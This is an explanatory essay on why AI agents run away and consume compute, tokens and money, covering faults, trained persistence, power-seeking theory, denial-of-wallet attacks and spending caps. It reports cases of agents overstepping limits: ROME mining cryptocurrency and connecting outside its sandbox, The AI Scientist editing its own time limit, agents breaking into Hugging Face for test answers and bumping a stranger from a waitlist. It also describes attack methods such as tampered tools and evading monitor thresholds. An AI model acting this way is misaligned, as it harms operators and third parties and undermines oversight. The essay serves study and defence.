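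Another user had Codex examine its own source code and reported that subagents inherit the parent's conversation by default, except for some items such as reasoning and records of tool calls. The developer jif-oai also mentions in *Add MultiAgentV2 root and subagent context hints* that subagents can inherit the parent's history. The mechanism is well supported, but the evidence for the figure of 2.6 is weaker because it comes from one informal comparison of two machines whose work may have differed.

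In the formula, an inherited history increases *s*, which the subagent sends at every turn. Over 20 turns, another 100,000 tokens of inherited history raises the total from 580,000 tokens to 2.58 million. Inheritance saves the subagent from having to rediscover what its parent already found, but a subagent with a small, separate task may need almost none of that history.

### Files and processes that nobody removes

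An agent can finish its task and leave processes running. In the experiment that Shapira and colleagues describe, a researcher asked an agent to write the time of its last check into a file and watch whether the file went out of date. The agent started two background scripts that looped endlessly, then reported that the set-up was complete. When the researcher asked what would happen with ten such files, the agent correctly predicted wasted resources and processes that would be hard to stop later, but left the two scripts running.

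The researcher had designed that request to produce a loop, and it contained no end point. When asked simply to watch for changed files until nothing changed, the same agent checked for about three minutes and stopped.

Leftover processes accumulate. If an agent leaves one running each day, 30 are running after 30 days, and together they have run for 465 process-days. Because the number of processes grows in proportion to time, their total consumption grows with the square of time.

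Stored records can grow in the same way. A second OpenClaw bug report summarised in oolong-tea-2026 is about transcripts, the files where the program saves each conversation. OpenClaw removed old material from the transcripts of its periodic check-ins but let those of ordinary sessions grow without limit. The user who reported the problem had written a small program to shorten any transcript over 100 KB.

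Such files can cause trouble long before the disk is full. The note on an OpenClaw fix describes a file that listed all sessions and kept growing. OpenClaw rewrote the entire file several times at every check-in, by default every half-hour, so the total amount written grew roughly with the square of the number of sessions. Once the file passed 50 MB, reading it blocked the rest of the program for so long that Telegram messages timed out and the agent stopped responding. The fix deleted entries older than 30 days and kept at most the newest 500.

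Restarting an agent frees only some of the resources it is using. Anthropic advises users to restart Claude Code when a session's memory passes 2.5 GB, which frees the memory and lets them continue the conversation. A restart doesn't shrink files on disk, and it may not end background scripts. It also doesn't cancel rented servers, so switching off the DN42 agent would not by itself have stopped AWS from charging for them.

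### Busy without progress

When these mechanisms occur together, their effects multiply. Suppose an agent starts five subagents and each of those starts five more, making 31 agents, and an error that none of them can fix keeps each one working for 100 turns instead of 10. Neither 31 agents nor 100 turns would look alarming on its own, but the agents send 338 million tokens in total, nearly 1,800 times as many as one agent would have sent in ten turns.

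Hou and colleagues describe a sample virtual assistant, published by NVIDIA, that retries whenever the model returns an empty reply. The program adds an instruction to give a real answer, then calls the model again. These few lines of code combine two mechanisms: the number of attempts has no limit, and each attempt is slightly more expensive than the last because the prompt has grown.

*GPT-5.6*, a user's report from July 2026, describes how Codex made about 25,660 calls between midday and 4 a.m. the next day, using up the user's allowance without producing any of the images the user wanted. The sessions kept checking whether an image was ready but never reached the step that would create one. One session started 76 times in 29 hours. Codex recorded 399 compactions on 29 July, and several sessions compacted 13 or 14 times within a single minute.

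SyFI TraceLab's *How many context compactions does a coding session undergo?* reports that only 8.8 per cent of 8,058 recorded sessions had any compaction, and the Codex sessions that did averaged about four. Fourteen in a minute is far more than that, and perhaps should not be taken literally, because a model usually needs more than a few seconds to summarise a long history. Some entries may be old events that Codex logged again when it reopened a session. The exhausted allowance still suggests that much of the activity was real. The user first described 9.31 billion tokens as billed, then corrected this, because 97.9 per cent of them were cached text sent again.

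The user found no quota, rate-limit or image-generation errors in the logs. A monitor that checked only for errors, or only that the agent was active, would have missed the fault. Unusually long calls are not a dependable sign either. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), a report on two of NVIDIA's models, describes runs in which a model investigated a question thoroughly, reached a conclusion and then kept reopening it. The model made more calls than usual, but they stayed at their ordinary length until near the end. This happened in 153 of 776 runs of a banking test, and in only one after a further stage of training.

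Repetition is a better clue, but it also occurs in successful work. Bai and colleagues found that the more expensive runs of a task viewed and edited the same files more often, without a matching gain in accuracy. But even on problems that every model solved, about half of the more expensive models' file actions were repeats.

An observer can also mistake a conversation that a person is keeping going for a runaway loop. Before their deliberate tests, Shapira and colleagues saw two agents replying to each other repeatedly, and the agents' owner panicked and shut one down. A person had actually been prompting the agents to continue every few messages.

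## Does the agent seek resources, or does it only fail to stop?

There are two competing explanations for runaway agents. The first is that an ordinary software fault, such as a missing limit or a retry loop, keeps the agent working, and it consumes resources as a side effect. The second is that the agent acquires resources as a means to an end, because memory, processors and money help with almost any goal.

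The two explanations predict different behaviour. An agent that only fails to stop would use up resources by repeating steps, waste a lot of them and store none for later. Correcting the code or adding a turn limit should end the problem. An agent that seeks resources would obtain capacity before it needs it, use it efficiently and look for another source when one is cut off. It would do this in unrelated tasks, and more often as models get better at planning.

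### Why resources might help with any goal

In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2007) argued that advanced AI systems of any design will have certain "drives", tendencies that appear unless designers explicitly counteract them, including a drive to acquire resources. In a talk about the paper, *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), he gave the example of a robot whose only goal is to play chess. More computing power would let the robot consider more moves, and its goal gives it no reason to care who was already using that power, so Omohundro expected it to steal resources.

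The argument assumes that the system takes the actions most likely to achieve its goal. Omohundro thought self-improving systems would move toward this behaviour because inconsistent preferences are wasteful. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will keep travelling in circles, using time and energy without ending up better off. Most runaway agents look more like this traveller than like the chess robot. Omohundro also lists a drive to use resources efficiently, which the DN42 agent did not show when it rented five large servers for a job that one small server could have done.

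*The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) gave the argument its usual name, the instrumental convergence thesis. The thesis holds that some intermediate goals, such as acquiring resources and self-preservation, make an agent more likely to achieve a wide range of final goals, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. Bostrom considers the word "drive" unhelpful because it suggests an urge. He points out that people file tax returns to avoid trouble, and we wouldn't say they have a drive to file them. An agent could similarly rent servers only because they are useful for its task.

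Bostrom was mainly writing about a superintelligence, a system that reasons far better than any human. He added that acquiring resources may often not be worthwhile for agents that can't easily get them or turn them into something useful. Current agents are much weaker than a superintelligence, but a cloud account makes resources very easy for them to acquire, since a single command can rent a server at someone else's expense.

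*Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) presents a mathematical model of an agent in a world divided into regions, where the agent's goal assigns a value to the state of each region. In this model, extra resources never reduce what the agent can do, so it will take resources from a region it is indifferent to whenever doing so yields at least as much as it uses and helps the agent elsewhere. If an agent's goal covers a ledger but not the operator's bank balance, the balance is a region the agent is indifferent to.

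### What the theorem about power proves

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) proves a result about which actions are best for most goals. The proof uses a Markov decision process, a model in which an agent moves between a finite number of states by choosing actions. A reward function represents the agent's goal by giving each state a number. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and it is optimal if no other policy collects more reward.

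Suppose a program can either shut down, which leaves it in state A forever, or continue running and then settle in state B or state C. Rewards of 1, 2 and 3 can be assigned to the three states in six ways. A gets the highest reward in two of these assignments, so shutting down is best in those two and continuing is best in the other four. If the program could settle in any of nine states instead of two, continuing would be best in 90 per cent of the possible assignments.

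The theorem generalises this example to agents that maximise their average reward over the long run. If the lasting outcomes available after action X include a copy of those available after action Y, then X is optimal under at least as many of the reshuffled reward functions as Y. Shutting down usually leaves only one lasting outcome, so avoiding shutdown is optimal under most of these reward functions.

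Turner and colleagues also define the power of a state *s*, which measures how well an agent in that state could do across many possible goals:

POWER(*s*, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[*V*(*s*, γ) − *R*(*s*)]

Here γ is the weight the agent gives to future rewards, *V* is the most reward it could collect starting from *s*, *R* is the reward in *s* itself, and E is the average over reward functions. If each reward is a random number between 0 and 1, a state the agent can never leave has a power of 1/2, and a state that lets it settle in either of two places has a power of 2/3. With *k* places the power is *k*/(*k* + 1), which is 0.91 for ten and 0.99 for a hundred. Each extra option adds less than the one before, so even a small penalty per option would eventually exceed the gain from acquiring another.

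The theorem covers keeping options open and avoiding shutdown. Turner and colleagues only conjecture that optimal policies also tend to accumulate resources at the expense of other agents. Their proofs apply to optimal policies in finite environments that the agent can observe completely, which excludes almost all practical work. In the theorem, "most" gives equal weight to every reshuffling of the rewards, but developers choose rewards deliberately, as the paper acknowledges. If developers reward a coding agent only for handing over a working repair, finishing the run may be optimal.

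### Would a trained model take what is useful?

Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, argues that instrumental convergence combines two claims, that resources would help an agent achieve its goals and that the agent will pursue those resources. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness and other people's welfare. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) makes the same distinction. A model that has learned to follow instructions and respect permissions may also leave useful resources alone. Experiments are needed to measure how reliably it does so, because the theorems don't establish this.

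Thorstad also points out that the reward used in training may differ from what the trained model pursues. Training adjusts a model until it scores well, and many internal processes can produce a good score. A theorem about the best possible policy for a reward therefore doesn't directly describe a model trained with that reward.

Two later results narrow this gap. Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, show that many non-optimal ways of making decisions also tend to produce power-seeking, provided that they are "retargetable", which roughly means that changing their settings can direct them towards different outcomes. Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, assume that training gives an agent some goal consistent with the rewards it received. Under further simplifying assumptions,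 they prove that the agent is likely to avoid shutdown in a new situation. However, their result doesn't cover memory or money, and it depends on the model having learned a goal.

Philosophers have also questioned which behaviour convergence favours. Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, finds that an agent with randomly selected desires tends to preserve those desires and to prefer choices that leave less to chance. Thorstad's summary of Gallow's findings also includes a tendency to keep options open, but doesn't mention resource acquisition. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, finds some truth in the claim that power is a convergent goal. But he warns that the claim may predict little, because we cannot always tell which options give an agent more power without knowing its goals. He considers it more predictive for agents with a good chance of near-absolute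 power. A coding agent with one rented server is very far from having such a chance, so the theory alone gives only weak grounds for expecting it to collect resources.

### When checking never ends

An agent can keep using resources after it has achieved its goal. Bostrom gives the example of an agent whose goal is to make 32 paperclips. After making them, it can use more resources to check that there are 32 and that they meet the specification, and then check again. Each check is worth less than the last, but the agent never becomes completely certain, so it continues as long as checking has no downside for it and no other action has a higher expected value.

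The same reasoning applies to a small repair. Suppose a coding agent has a 90 per cent chance of having fixed a bug, and each further check halves the chance of failure because the agent finds and corrects some mistakes. After *k* checks, the chance that the bug is fixed is 1 − 0.1 × 0.5<sup>*k*</sup>. Suppose each check costs 50 cents and an unfixed bug would cost the operator $100.

| Checks | Chance of success | Expected saving from the latest check | Total spent on checks |
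|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | – | $0 |
| 1 | 95% | $5.00 | $0.50 |
| 4 | 99.4% | $0.63 | $2.00 |
| 5 | 99.7% | $0.31 | $2.50 |
| 10 | 99.99% | $0.01 | $5.00 |
| 20 | 99.99999% | Less than $0.0001 | $10.00 |

The operator would want the agent to stop after four checks, because the fifth costs 50 cents and saves only 31 cents. An agent that maximises the chance of success would correctly reason that it should carry out the fifth check and the twentieth, because each one raises that chance slightly and its goal leaves out the cost.

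The agent would also stop after four checks if its goal were to maximise the expected saving minus the spending. But it would need estimates of the cost of a failure and the cost of its own work, and Bai and colleagues found that models tend to underestimate their token use.

The example is idealised. Repeated checks by one model miss the same kinds of error, so the real chance of success may level off well below 100 per cent. The example shows only that a modest goal doesn't by itself limit the effort spent on it, not that language models actually calculate such probabilities.

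### Settling for good enough

In the 1950s, the economist Herbert Simon described an alternative to maximising, which he called satisficing. A satisficer sets a threshold and accepts the first option that meets it. With a threshold of 99 per cent, the agent in the example would stop after four checks.

A satisficer may never stop if its threshold is out of reach. An agent that works on a bug until it is 99 per cent confident in its fix will keep working if it cannot fix the bug, unless it has a rule for giving up. A wasteful plan can also meet the threshold. If one small server is enough to index a network, five large servers are enough too, and a satisficer that considers the large ones first has no reason to look further.

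Jessica Taylor proposed quantilization in *Quantilizers* (2016) to make extreme plans less likely. A quantilizer starts with a set of ordinary plans, such as those competent engineers would produce. It ranks them by expected performance and chooses at random from the best fraction, *q*, instead of taking the top one.

Suppose 2 in every 1,000 engineers' plans for a network scan use far too many servers, and these two are slightly more likely to succeed than the rest. A maximiser always chooses one of them. A quantilizer with *q* = 10 per cent chooses at random from the best 100 of every 1,000 plans, so it picks an oversized one 2 per cent of the time. That is ten times as often as the engineers would, and this factor can never exceed 1/*q*.

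This guarantee depends on the original collection. If engineers' scripts often retry forever, the quantilizer's scripts will too. The guarantee also weakens when an agent makes many choices in a row. With *q* = 10 per cent, a harmful sequence of three actions could become up to 1,000 times as likely, and for a sequence of 20 the limit is too high to offer any protection. Choosing a complete plan at the start would avoid this problem, but agents are useful largely because they respond to what they find along the way. Even when quantilization works, it makes excessive consumption less likely but does not cap it.

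### Unrequested mining by ROME

The most widely reported case of an agent taking computing power for a purpose of its own comes from a team affiliated with the Chinese company Alibaba. *Let It Flow* (2025) describes how the team used reinforcement learning to train ROME, an agent for programming and similar work. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely.

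Alibaba Cloud's firewall raised alerts about traffic from the servers used to train the agent ROME. Some of the traffic was consistent with cryptocurrency mining, in which computers earn digital money by performing calculations. The team first suspected a wrong setting or an intruder, but the alerts recurred in several runs and coincided with episodes in which ROME was running code. The team concluded that ROME had diverted graphics processors to mining and made unauthorised network connections outside its sandbox. Its prompts contained no instructions to do either, and its tasks required neither.

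The team calls these events "instrumental side effects", but that label doesn't fit the evidence well. Mining would be instrumental if it helped the agent with its task, and the team says the task didn't need it. Mining earns money by using processor time that the agent could have used for its work, and *Let It Flow* doesn't report that ROME received or spent any money. If mining had raised the agent's scores, training should have made it steadily more common, but the team saw no clear pattern over time.

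Other explanations are possible. The model may have reproduced mining commands from text it learned from. Or a task may have included software with a hidden mining program, since the team drew its programming tasks from more than 20,000 code repositories. The team reports having logs of the agent starting the relevant commands, but an agent that unknowingly installed such software would leave similar logs. Outsiders can't tell these possibilities apart without the commands, the amounts mined or the number of episodes. Axios' *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* reports that neither the team nor Alibaba immediately responded to requests for comment.

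*Let It Flow* also contains evidence of agents that simply took too long. Most training attempts finished quickly, but a small fraction continued until they reached the maximum context length, leaving many processors underused while the system waited. Some of these may have involved difficult tasks that needed the time. The mining surprised the team, but they evidently expected infinite loops and redundant operations, because they checked their recorded runs for both.

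### The AI Scientist's time limit

An older system showed both kinds of behaviour. In August 2024, the Japanese company Sakana AI published *The AI Scientist*, a paper about a program that used language models to propose experiments, write and run the code, and draft papers. Sakana had set a time limit on experiments. When some ran over it, the program tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiments faster.

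Extending the limit would have given the program more processor time for its task, as the resource-seeking explanation predicts. But the program also made changes that gave it nothing useful and look like ordinary programming mistakes. One made it relaunch itself repeatedly, and the number of processes grew until a person intervened. Another saved a copy of the model at every training step, which took up nearly a terabyte of storage.

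The attempt to extend the limit may have been similar to those mistakes. Programmers often respond to a timeout error by raising the timeout, and the code used to train models contains many examples of this. Whatever the explanation, a limit does not reliably contain an agent that can edit it.

### Persistence that training rewards

Training can also produce an agent that doesn't give up. Suppose an agent receives a reward of 1 for solving a task and 0 for failing, with no penalty for the tokens it uses. If each attempt has an independent 1 per cent chance of success, an agent that stops after ten attempts succeeds 9.6 per cent of the time, while one that makes a hundred succeeds 63 per cent of the time. Training will favour the second agent. If it later meets a task it cannot solve, continuing to try only wastes resources.

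ROME's programming tasks gave it little opportunity to learn when to give up. The team's system ran a reference solution to confirm that each task was solvable before accepting it. This is sensible because faulty tasks give misleading scores, but an agent trained only on solvable tasks never scores better for recognising that a task is impossible. In Krakovna and Kramar's terms, the training rewards are consistent with both "solve the task" and "solve the task unless it is hopeless".

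Some evidence from other models supports this explanation. The eight models that Bai and colleagues tested generally used more tokens on faults that none of them could fix. In NVIDIA's Nemotron models, a further stage of training almost eliminated the habit of reopening settled questions. A model could behave in either way without valuing resources. But to measure how much of the persistence comes from the rewards, researchers would need to train otherwise identical agents with and without a penalty for using tokens, or with and without impossible tasks.

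Persistence can still lead an agent to take things. In Tuquero's *AI agents are hacking systems without any input from humans* (2026), the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer says that developers train some agents to keep trying, and sometimes give them impossible tasks. Some agents given such tasks have tried to cheat, for instance by connecting to the internet or using other resources without permission. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a tech company, after concluding that the company would have the solution. A month later, a man asked an assistant to book a gym class, and it removed another person from the waiting list and moved the man up a place.

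In both cases, the agents took something their task called for, a solution or a place in a class. The Codex session that switched to a paid API after reaching its subscription limit did the same with tokens. The resource-seeking explanation is correct about these agents in a narrow sense, since they obtained what they lacked to finish their tasks. But Tuquero doesn't report that they built up money or computing power for general use, which the broader theory also predicts. ROME's mining is the closest match for that prediction, but its cause is uncertain. The California company's agent might be another match, but nobody has published enough about it to tell.

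For most recorded runaways, a fault or trained persistence is therefore the better explanation. Researchers could test this more directly by giving agents one small server, letting them rent more for free, and comparing easy tasks that need only that server with impossible tasks. If agents rented extra servers even for the easy tasks, that would support the resource-seeking explanation. Renting them only after repeated failures would more likely indicate persistence.

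## When is a task-hungry agent more dangerous than a malicious one?

A task-hungry agent that runs out of control because of a fault or trained persistence has no harmful aim. On live systems that people depend on, it could plausibly do more damage than a malicious agent, but only through resource exhaustion, where the losses are money, capacity and interrupted work. An attacker can steal customer records, falsify them or demand a ransom, and an agent that only repeats a test does none of these things.

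One testable version of the claim is that, over a year on the same system, runaway agents use up more of the operator's resources than attackers do. Attackers here include people who take control of an agent or steal its credentials, such as access keys.

### Access, monitoring and opportunity

A task-hungry agent starts with valid credentials, which an attacker has to break in to get. Such credentials can be used to run up a large bill quickly. InfoQ reports that the theft of a small agency's AWS keys led to a $14,000 charge for one day, more than 77 years of the agency's usual bills. The agency had experimented with a chatbot on Bedrock, Amazon's service for running AI models, and attackers extracted the chatbot's long-lived keys from a rented server. The agency had planned to use Haiku, a small model, and expected to pay less than $100, but the keys gave full access to Bedrock, where AWS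 had made every model available by default.

Once the attackers had the keys, AWS accepted their requests just as it accepted the chatbot's. An agent has valid credentials from the start, so a runaway agent is more likely than an attack, which requires stealing them first, but each incident isn't more expensive. The cost depends on what the key allows, and both these keys and the DN42 agent's allowed far more than the job needed.

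TechRadar's *Cloud and AI bills looking a bit high?* reports another argument, from the data security company Forcepoint: security monitoring is set up to catch intruders, so it misses an agent using its own key. Forcepoint researcher Jyotika Singh adds that security teams rarely watch cloud bills and finance departments rarely examine how agents are designed. Forcepoint sells security products, and TechRadar gives no measurements to support the claim, but the reasoning is sound for tools that search only for malware or break-ins.

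However, the same gap in monitoring also helps thieves. InfoQ points out that the card charge, not a warning from AWS, revealed the key theft, as in the DN42 case. Intrusion monitoring also catches some agents that no attacker controls, such as ROME, whose mining triggered a firewall alert. A company that monitored its spending as closely as its logins would notice both thefts and runaway agents sooner.

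The best argument for the claim is that every routine task is another chance to fail. Suppose a company's agents carry out 200 tasks a day for 250 days a year, or 50,000 tasks, and one task in 10,000 becomes a runaway. The company should expect five runaways a year, and the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.9999<sup>50,000</sup>, or 99.3 per cent. If it doubles the number of tasks, it should expect ten. The number of thefts depends less on the number of tasks than on how many keys are exposed and how many people are looking for them.

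The rate of one in 10,000 is invented, and a real one can't be estimated from published incidents. The calculation also treats the tasks as independent, which they often aren't. A corrupted record like the one that trapped the accounting agent could cause several runaways in a week and then none once someone repairs it. An attacker blocked on one route can try another, so repairs reduce attacks less reliably.

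### Why some attackers hold back

Some attackers benefit from leaving a system in working order. A person who secretly mines cryptocurrency on a company's servers earns money only until somebody notices, so slowing the servers too much reduces the miner's earnings. Suppose a miner using all the capacity of ten servers would be caught after two days, while one using a tenth of it would last 100 days. The second miner would get 100 server-days of work, compared with 20 for the first.

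A runaway gains nothing from such restraint, because staying unnoticed does not help with its task. It can fill a machine's memory and stop every other program within minutes. In this example, the restrained miner uses five times as much computing power as the greedy one, but it leaves the company's own programs with 90 per cent of the capacity throughout. A runaway that took everything for two days would cause a much worse outage while using far less computing power in total than the restrained miner. The runaway is more dangerous if the company loses more from downtime than from wasted capacity.

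The argument doesn't apply to all thieves, though. InfoQ contrasts mining with the theft of a key for AI models. Mining requires a thief to set up servers, avoid detection and turn the proceeds into money over several days. A thief with a model key can resell access immediately and has no servers to run, so it makes sense to use the key as fast as possible before someone cancels it, with no more restraint than a runaway agent shows.

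The recorded spending rates fit this. The stolen key cost its owner an average of $583 an hour over the day, about twice the DN42 agent's hourly rate. But the accounting agent, which no thief was using, spent the fastest of the three, running up about $50,000 in under an hour.

### Comparing expected losses

A company can compare the two risks by estimating what each would cost in an average year:

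expected yearly loss = frequency × (spending rate × time to stop + disruption)

Frequency is the number of incidents a year. The bill for one incident is the spending rate multiplied by the time to stop, and disruption is the cost of the work the incident interrupts.

The DN42 scan cost $6,531.30 in one day, and the stolen-key case cost $14,000 in one day. Suppose there is one such theft a year and one runaway agent a month. Leaving out disruption, because neither account gives a cost for it, the theft costs $14,000 a year and the runaways cost 12 × $6,531.30, or about $78,000. Each runaway costs less than half as much as the theft, but together they cost more than five times as much.

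This ranking depends on the invented frequencies. Runaways cost more in total than thefts if there are at least 2.2 runaways per theft. If AWS reduced every runaway's bill to $1,894, as it did for the DN42 operator, that threshold would rise to about 7.4, though AWS might reduce later bills by less.

A hard spending cap can make a thief with a stolen key more dangerous than a task-hungry agent. If a company capped each agent's spending at $200, an agent spending at the DN42 agent's average rate would be stopped after about 44 minutes. The cap might also stop a thief, unless the stolen key has administrator rights that allow the thief to remove it.

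| Limit on spending | One theft a year | Twelve runaways a year |
|---|---|---|
| No cap | $14,000 | About $78,000 |
| $200 cap that only the attacker can lift | $14,000 | $2,400 |
| $200 cap that neither can lift | $200 | $2,400 |

In the second row, the attacker costs nearly six times as much as the runaways. In the third, the runaways again cost more because there are more of them, but neither loss is large. The company gains most from the cap when an agent's key cannot be used to change the cap, since a thief who steals the key can't change it either.

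The $2,400 total is correct only if the cap works every time. A cap based on billing data that arrives a day late would not have stopped the DN42 agent at $200. An agent may also find another way to spend, as the Codex session did when it switched from its subscription to a paid key. If more than about 15 per cent of the runaways escaped the cap and cost $6,531.30 each, the twelve runaways would again cost more in total than the theft.

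Disruption can have the same effect. A spending cap doesn't help when a machine's memory is full, and it can't recover the time people lose when a shared database stops. If each capped runaway also caused $1,000 of disruption, the twelve would cost $14,400 a year, slightly more than the theft.

The formula also gives only an average loss. A runaway happens during whatever task the agent is working on, but an attacker can look for the account with the highest spending limit and use it on a holiday weekend, when nobody is watching. A company that could pay twelve bills of $6,500 might not survive a single theft of $500,000. For that company, an attacker can be the greater danger even if the expected loss from runaways is higher.

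The claim is therefore most convincing for a company whose agents run often, can rent or call almost any service, and have no cap that stops them in time. It is much weaker if a limit reliably stops the agents but an attacker could still get around it.

### How attackers get around limits

An ordinary runaway agent is usually easy to recognise if someone measures the right thing, because it doesn't conceal its calls. A simple counter will stop it after the hundredth call, but an attacker who knows about this limit can stay just below it.

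Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of adaptation in *Persistent Billable State*, among other attacks that run up agents' bills. One attack starts with small demands and increases them only while the agent keeps responding, which suggests that it has not yet reached a limit. Another stays small at first because some monitors focus on the start of a session. The researchers designed these attacks themselves, so the tests show what an attacker could do but not how often such attacks happen.

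An attacker can also target the limit itself. In a study by Shapira and colleagues, a researcher impersonated an agent's owner. The agent refused in an existing channel, where it could see that the account was different. In a new private conversation, it accepted the false identity and complied with requests to shut down, delete files and give someone else administrator access. An agent with permission to raise its own budget might be equally easy to persuade.

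The AI Scientist could try to extend its own time limit, with no attacker involved, because the limit was in code it was allowed to change. If a limit is outside the agent's control, a runaway agent can't remove it, and neither can an attacker who can only act through the agent.

### When an outsider causes the runaway

The distinction between task-hungry and malicious agents no longer holds when an outsider causes a well-behaved agent to consume resources uncontrollably. The outsider has the harmful aim, but the agent is using its own credentials to work on a task that looks ordinary. It may keep going for the same reasons as any other runaway agent.

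Security researchers call this kind of attack denial of wallet, after denial of service, in which an attacker overloads a system so that other people can't use it. In a denial-of-wallet attack, the attacker cheaply triggers work that somebody else has to pay for. Zhang and colleagues credit earlier researchers with defining it for serverless computing, a cloud service that charges customers each time they use a program.

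Agents give attackers a new way to run up a customer's bill. If an attacker controls a website or tool that the agent consults, text from it may enter the agent's context, and the customer then pays for that text again at every later call. The attacker can do this without the customer's password or access to the customer's machines.

The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit that publishes lists of common software risks, classes denial of wallet as a form of "unbounded consumption". *LLM10:2025 Unbounded Consumption* applies this term to applications that let people run a language model excessively and without control. The possible results include interrupted service, financial loss and theft of the model, since someone who sends enough questions can train a copy on the answers. All six example scenarios involve an attacker, but the definition does not require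 one, so it also covers an agent that runs out of control by accident.

SC Media's *Simulation highlights OWASP LLM Top 10 risk of unbounded consumption* reports that unbounded consumption rose from tenth place in OWASP's 2025 list to sixth in 2026. According to Help Net Security's *OWASP 2026 LLM Top 10* (2026), practitioners' votes made up 75 per cent of the ranking, and data on 6,639 incidents made up the rest. The votes drove the risk's rise in the ranking, so the rise is better evidence that practitioners are worried about unbounded consumption than that it has become more common.

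SC Media also quotes an example from the 2026 list in which a turn costs about $0.001 at the start of a session and about $0.50 by the hundredth. If the cost rises evenly, the whole session costs about $25. No single request exceeds a limit, but many such sessions can cost hundreds of dollars. An honest customer with a long task would produce the same pattern.

An outsider may not need technical skill to make agents waste resources. Shapira and colleagues recorded a nine-day exchange between two agents that began with a request from a researcher who had no authority over either of them. In response to the request, one agent also set up a scheduled job to check for new messages indefinitely. The agents went on to design a system for coordinating with each other, spending their owner's resources on a project nobody had asked for.

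In another test, a researcher asked two agents to remember all their conversations with her, and each kept a file that grew with every exchange. She then sent more than ten emails with attachments of about 10 MB each, until an agent's owner confirmed that the email server had stopped working. This is weaker evidence of a problem specific to agents, because large attachments can fill any mailbox. But the agents didn't warn the owner about the shortage of space, which a person using the mailbox might have noticed.

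### How much can an outsider make an agent spend?

Several research teams have measured how far an outsider can increase an agent's resource use. In *Beyond Max Tokens*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) studied tools that an attacker has tampered with. The tampered tool led the agent through a long series of calls before returning the correct result. They tested six models on 464 questions, using a simulator to avoid affecting real services.

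*OverServe* (Yu, Mamo and colleagues, 2026) considers a malicious customer of a company that sells software by subscription. The customer pays a fixed fee, but the company pays for every model call, so extra work by the agent reduces the company's profit. The customer attacks by supplying a request and an additional tool. Each looks harmless when the company reviews it separately, but together they keep the agent checking whether something has finished.

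Zhang and colleagues did 243 runs with models from six families and recorded the token use that the providers reported. They focused on text that stays in the context and adds to the bill at every turn.

| Study | What the team measured | Largest increase | Amounts involved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues | Output tokens for one question, compared with a normal run | 658 times | 57,255 tokens instead of 87 |
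| Yu and colleagues | API requests for one task, compared with a baseline run | 94 times | In a separate case, 200 tool calls instead of 5 |
| Zhang and colleagues | Input tokens for a whole session, compared with its first call | 14,293 times | At most $3.40 a session, against $0.025 for normal sessions |

The largest ratio in the table is the least informative about cost. Zhang and colleagues divide the input for a whole session by the input for its first call, so any long session scores highly. Even without an attacker, a hundred-turn run that starts at 10,000 tokens and adds 2,000 a turn would score about 1,090. The dollar cost is a better guide. The most expensive attacked session cost only $3.40, though that was 136 times as much as the most expensive normal one.

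The normal run produced only 87 tokens, which also helps explain the 658-fold increase. At $4.50 per million, the 57,255 tokens in the longer run would cost 26 cents. But the effect wasn't limited to one model, and the smallest increase that Zhou and colleagues highlight was still 65-fold.

The tampered tools used up memory as well as money. When Zhou and colleagues ran 25 questions at once on eight graphics processors, the attacked runs filled between 35 and 74 per cent of the processors' space for the models' working data. If a company runs its own models, attacked questions could therefore leave less room for everyone else's, even though no provider bills the company.

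Results from more realistic systems may be lower. Clawdrain, an earlier study that Zhang and colleagues mention, attacked an OpenClaw agent connected to a real paid service and increased its token use by six to seven times. That study used a different kind of attack, so comparing its result with the larger increases doesn't show how much of them came from the simulator. Yu and colleagues report results for selected tasks, so their largest increase doesn't show what an average customer could achieve.

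Forcepoint's demonstration is weaker evidence of real costs. SC Media reports that a research agent without limits made 500 simulated tool calls and spent $10 after encountering a source that kept suggesting new topics, while an agent with limits made one call and spent two cents. But Forcepoint chose both the maximum of 500 calls and the price of two cents each, so the $10 follows from those choices. The company had not seen this kind of attack on a real system.

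At $3.40 a session, an attacker would need about 4,100 sessions to match the stolen-key bill, so a single induced runaway is a minor expense and the danger comes from repetition. For accidental faults, the frequency in the loss formula depends on chance and on how often the company uses its agents, but an attacker can raise it by starting more conversations with a public customer-service agent.

### Attacks that look like normal work

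A software company may not notice these attacks by checking its agents' results, because customers can still get the right answer while the company pays for the unnecessary work. Under attack, one of the models that Zhou and colleagues tested produced over 300 times as many tokens but still completed 96.2 per cent of its tasks, compared with 98.1 per cent without an attack. All the attacked runs in *OverServe* passed the checks for the original task.

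The tool calls can look normal as well. In *OverServe*, the additional tool completed each call properly and truthfully reported that some work was still pending. That work came from other activity on the system, and the agents usually stopped once the activity ended. In one task, creating a channel for a team's messages, the agent made 200 calls instead of five in each of its three attempts, and stopped only because the researchers had set a limit of 200.

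An honest customer could cause much the same thing by asking an agent to wait until a busy system is up to date. Someone reading the logs would see an ordinary request, accurate reports and repeated checks. They could tell that the agent had consumed too much, but perhaps not whether anyone had intended it.

Flaws that allow such attacks appear to be common. Zhang and colleagues cite a study, AgentDoS, that found 36 flaws allowing resource exhaustion in 16 of 20 open-source agents. They also scanned 3,830 public repositories of software that connects agents to tools, and found visible signs of a safeguard against excessive consumption in only 71. None had all four types of safeguard they looked for. The scan couldn't detect safeguards in other parts of an operator's system, so some of the operators without visible safeguards may still be protected.

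Limits outside the agent work against both these attacks and accidental runaways because they don't depend on who caused the consumption or why. In replays of recorded sessions, the limits that Zhang and colleagues designed contained all 41 attacks that kept adding to the bill.

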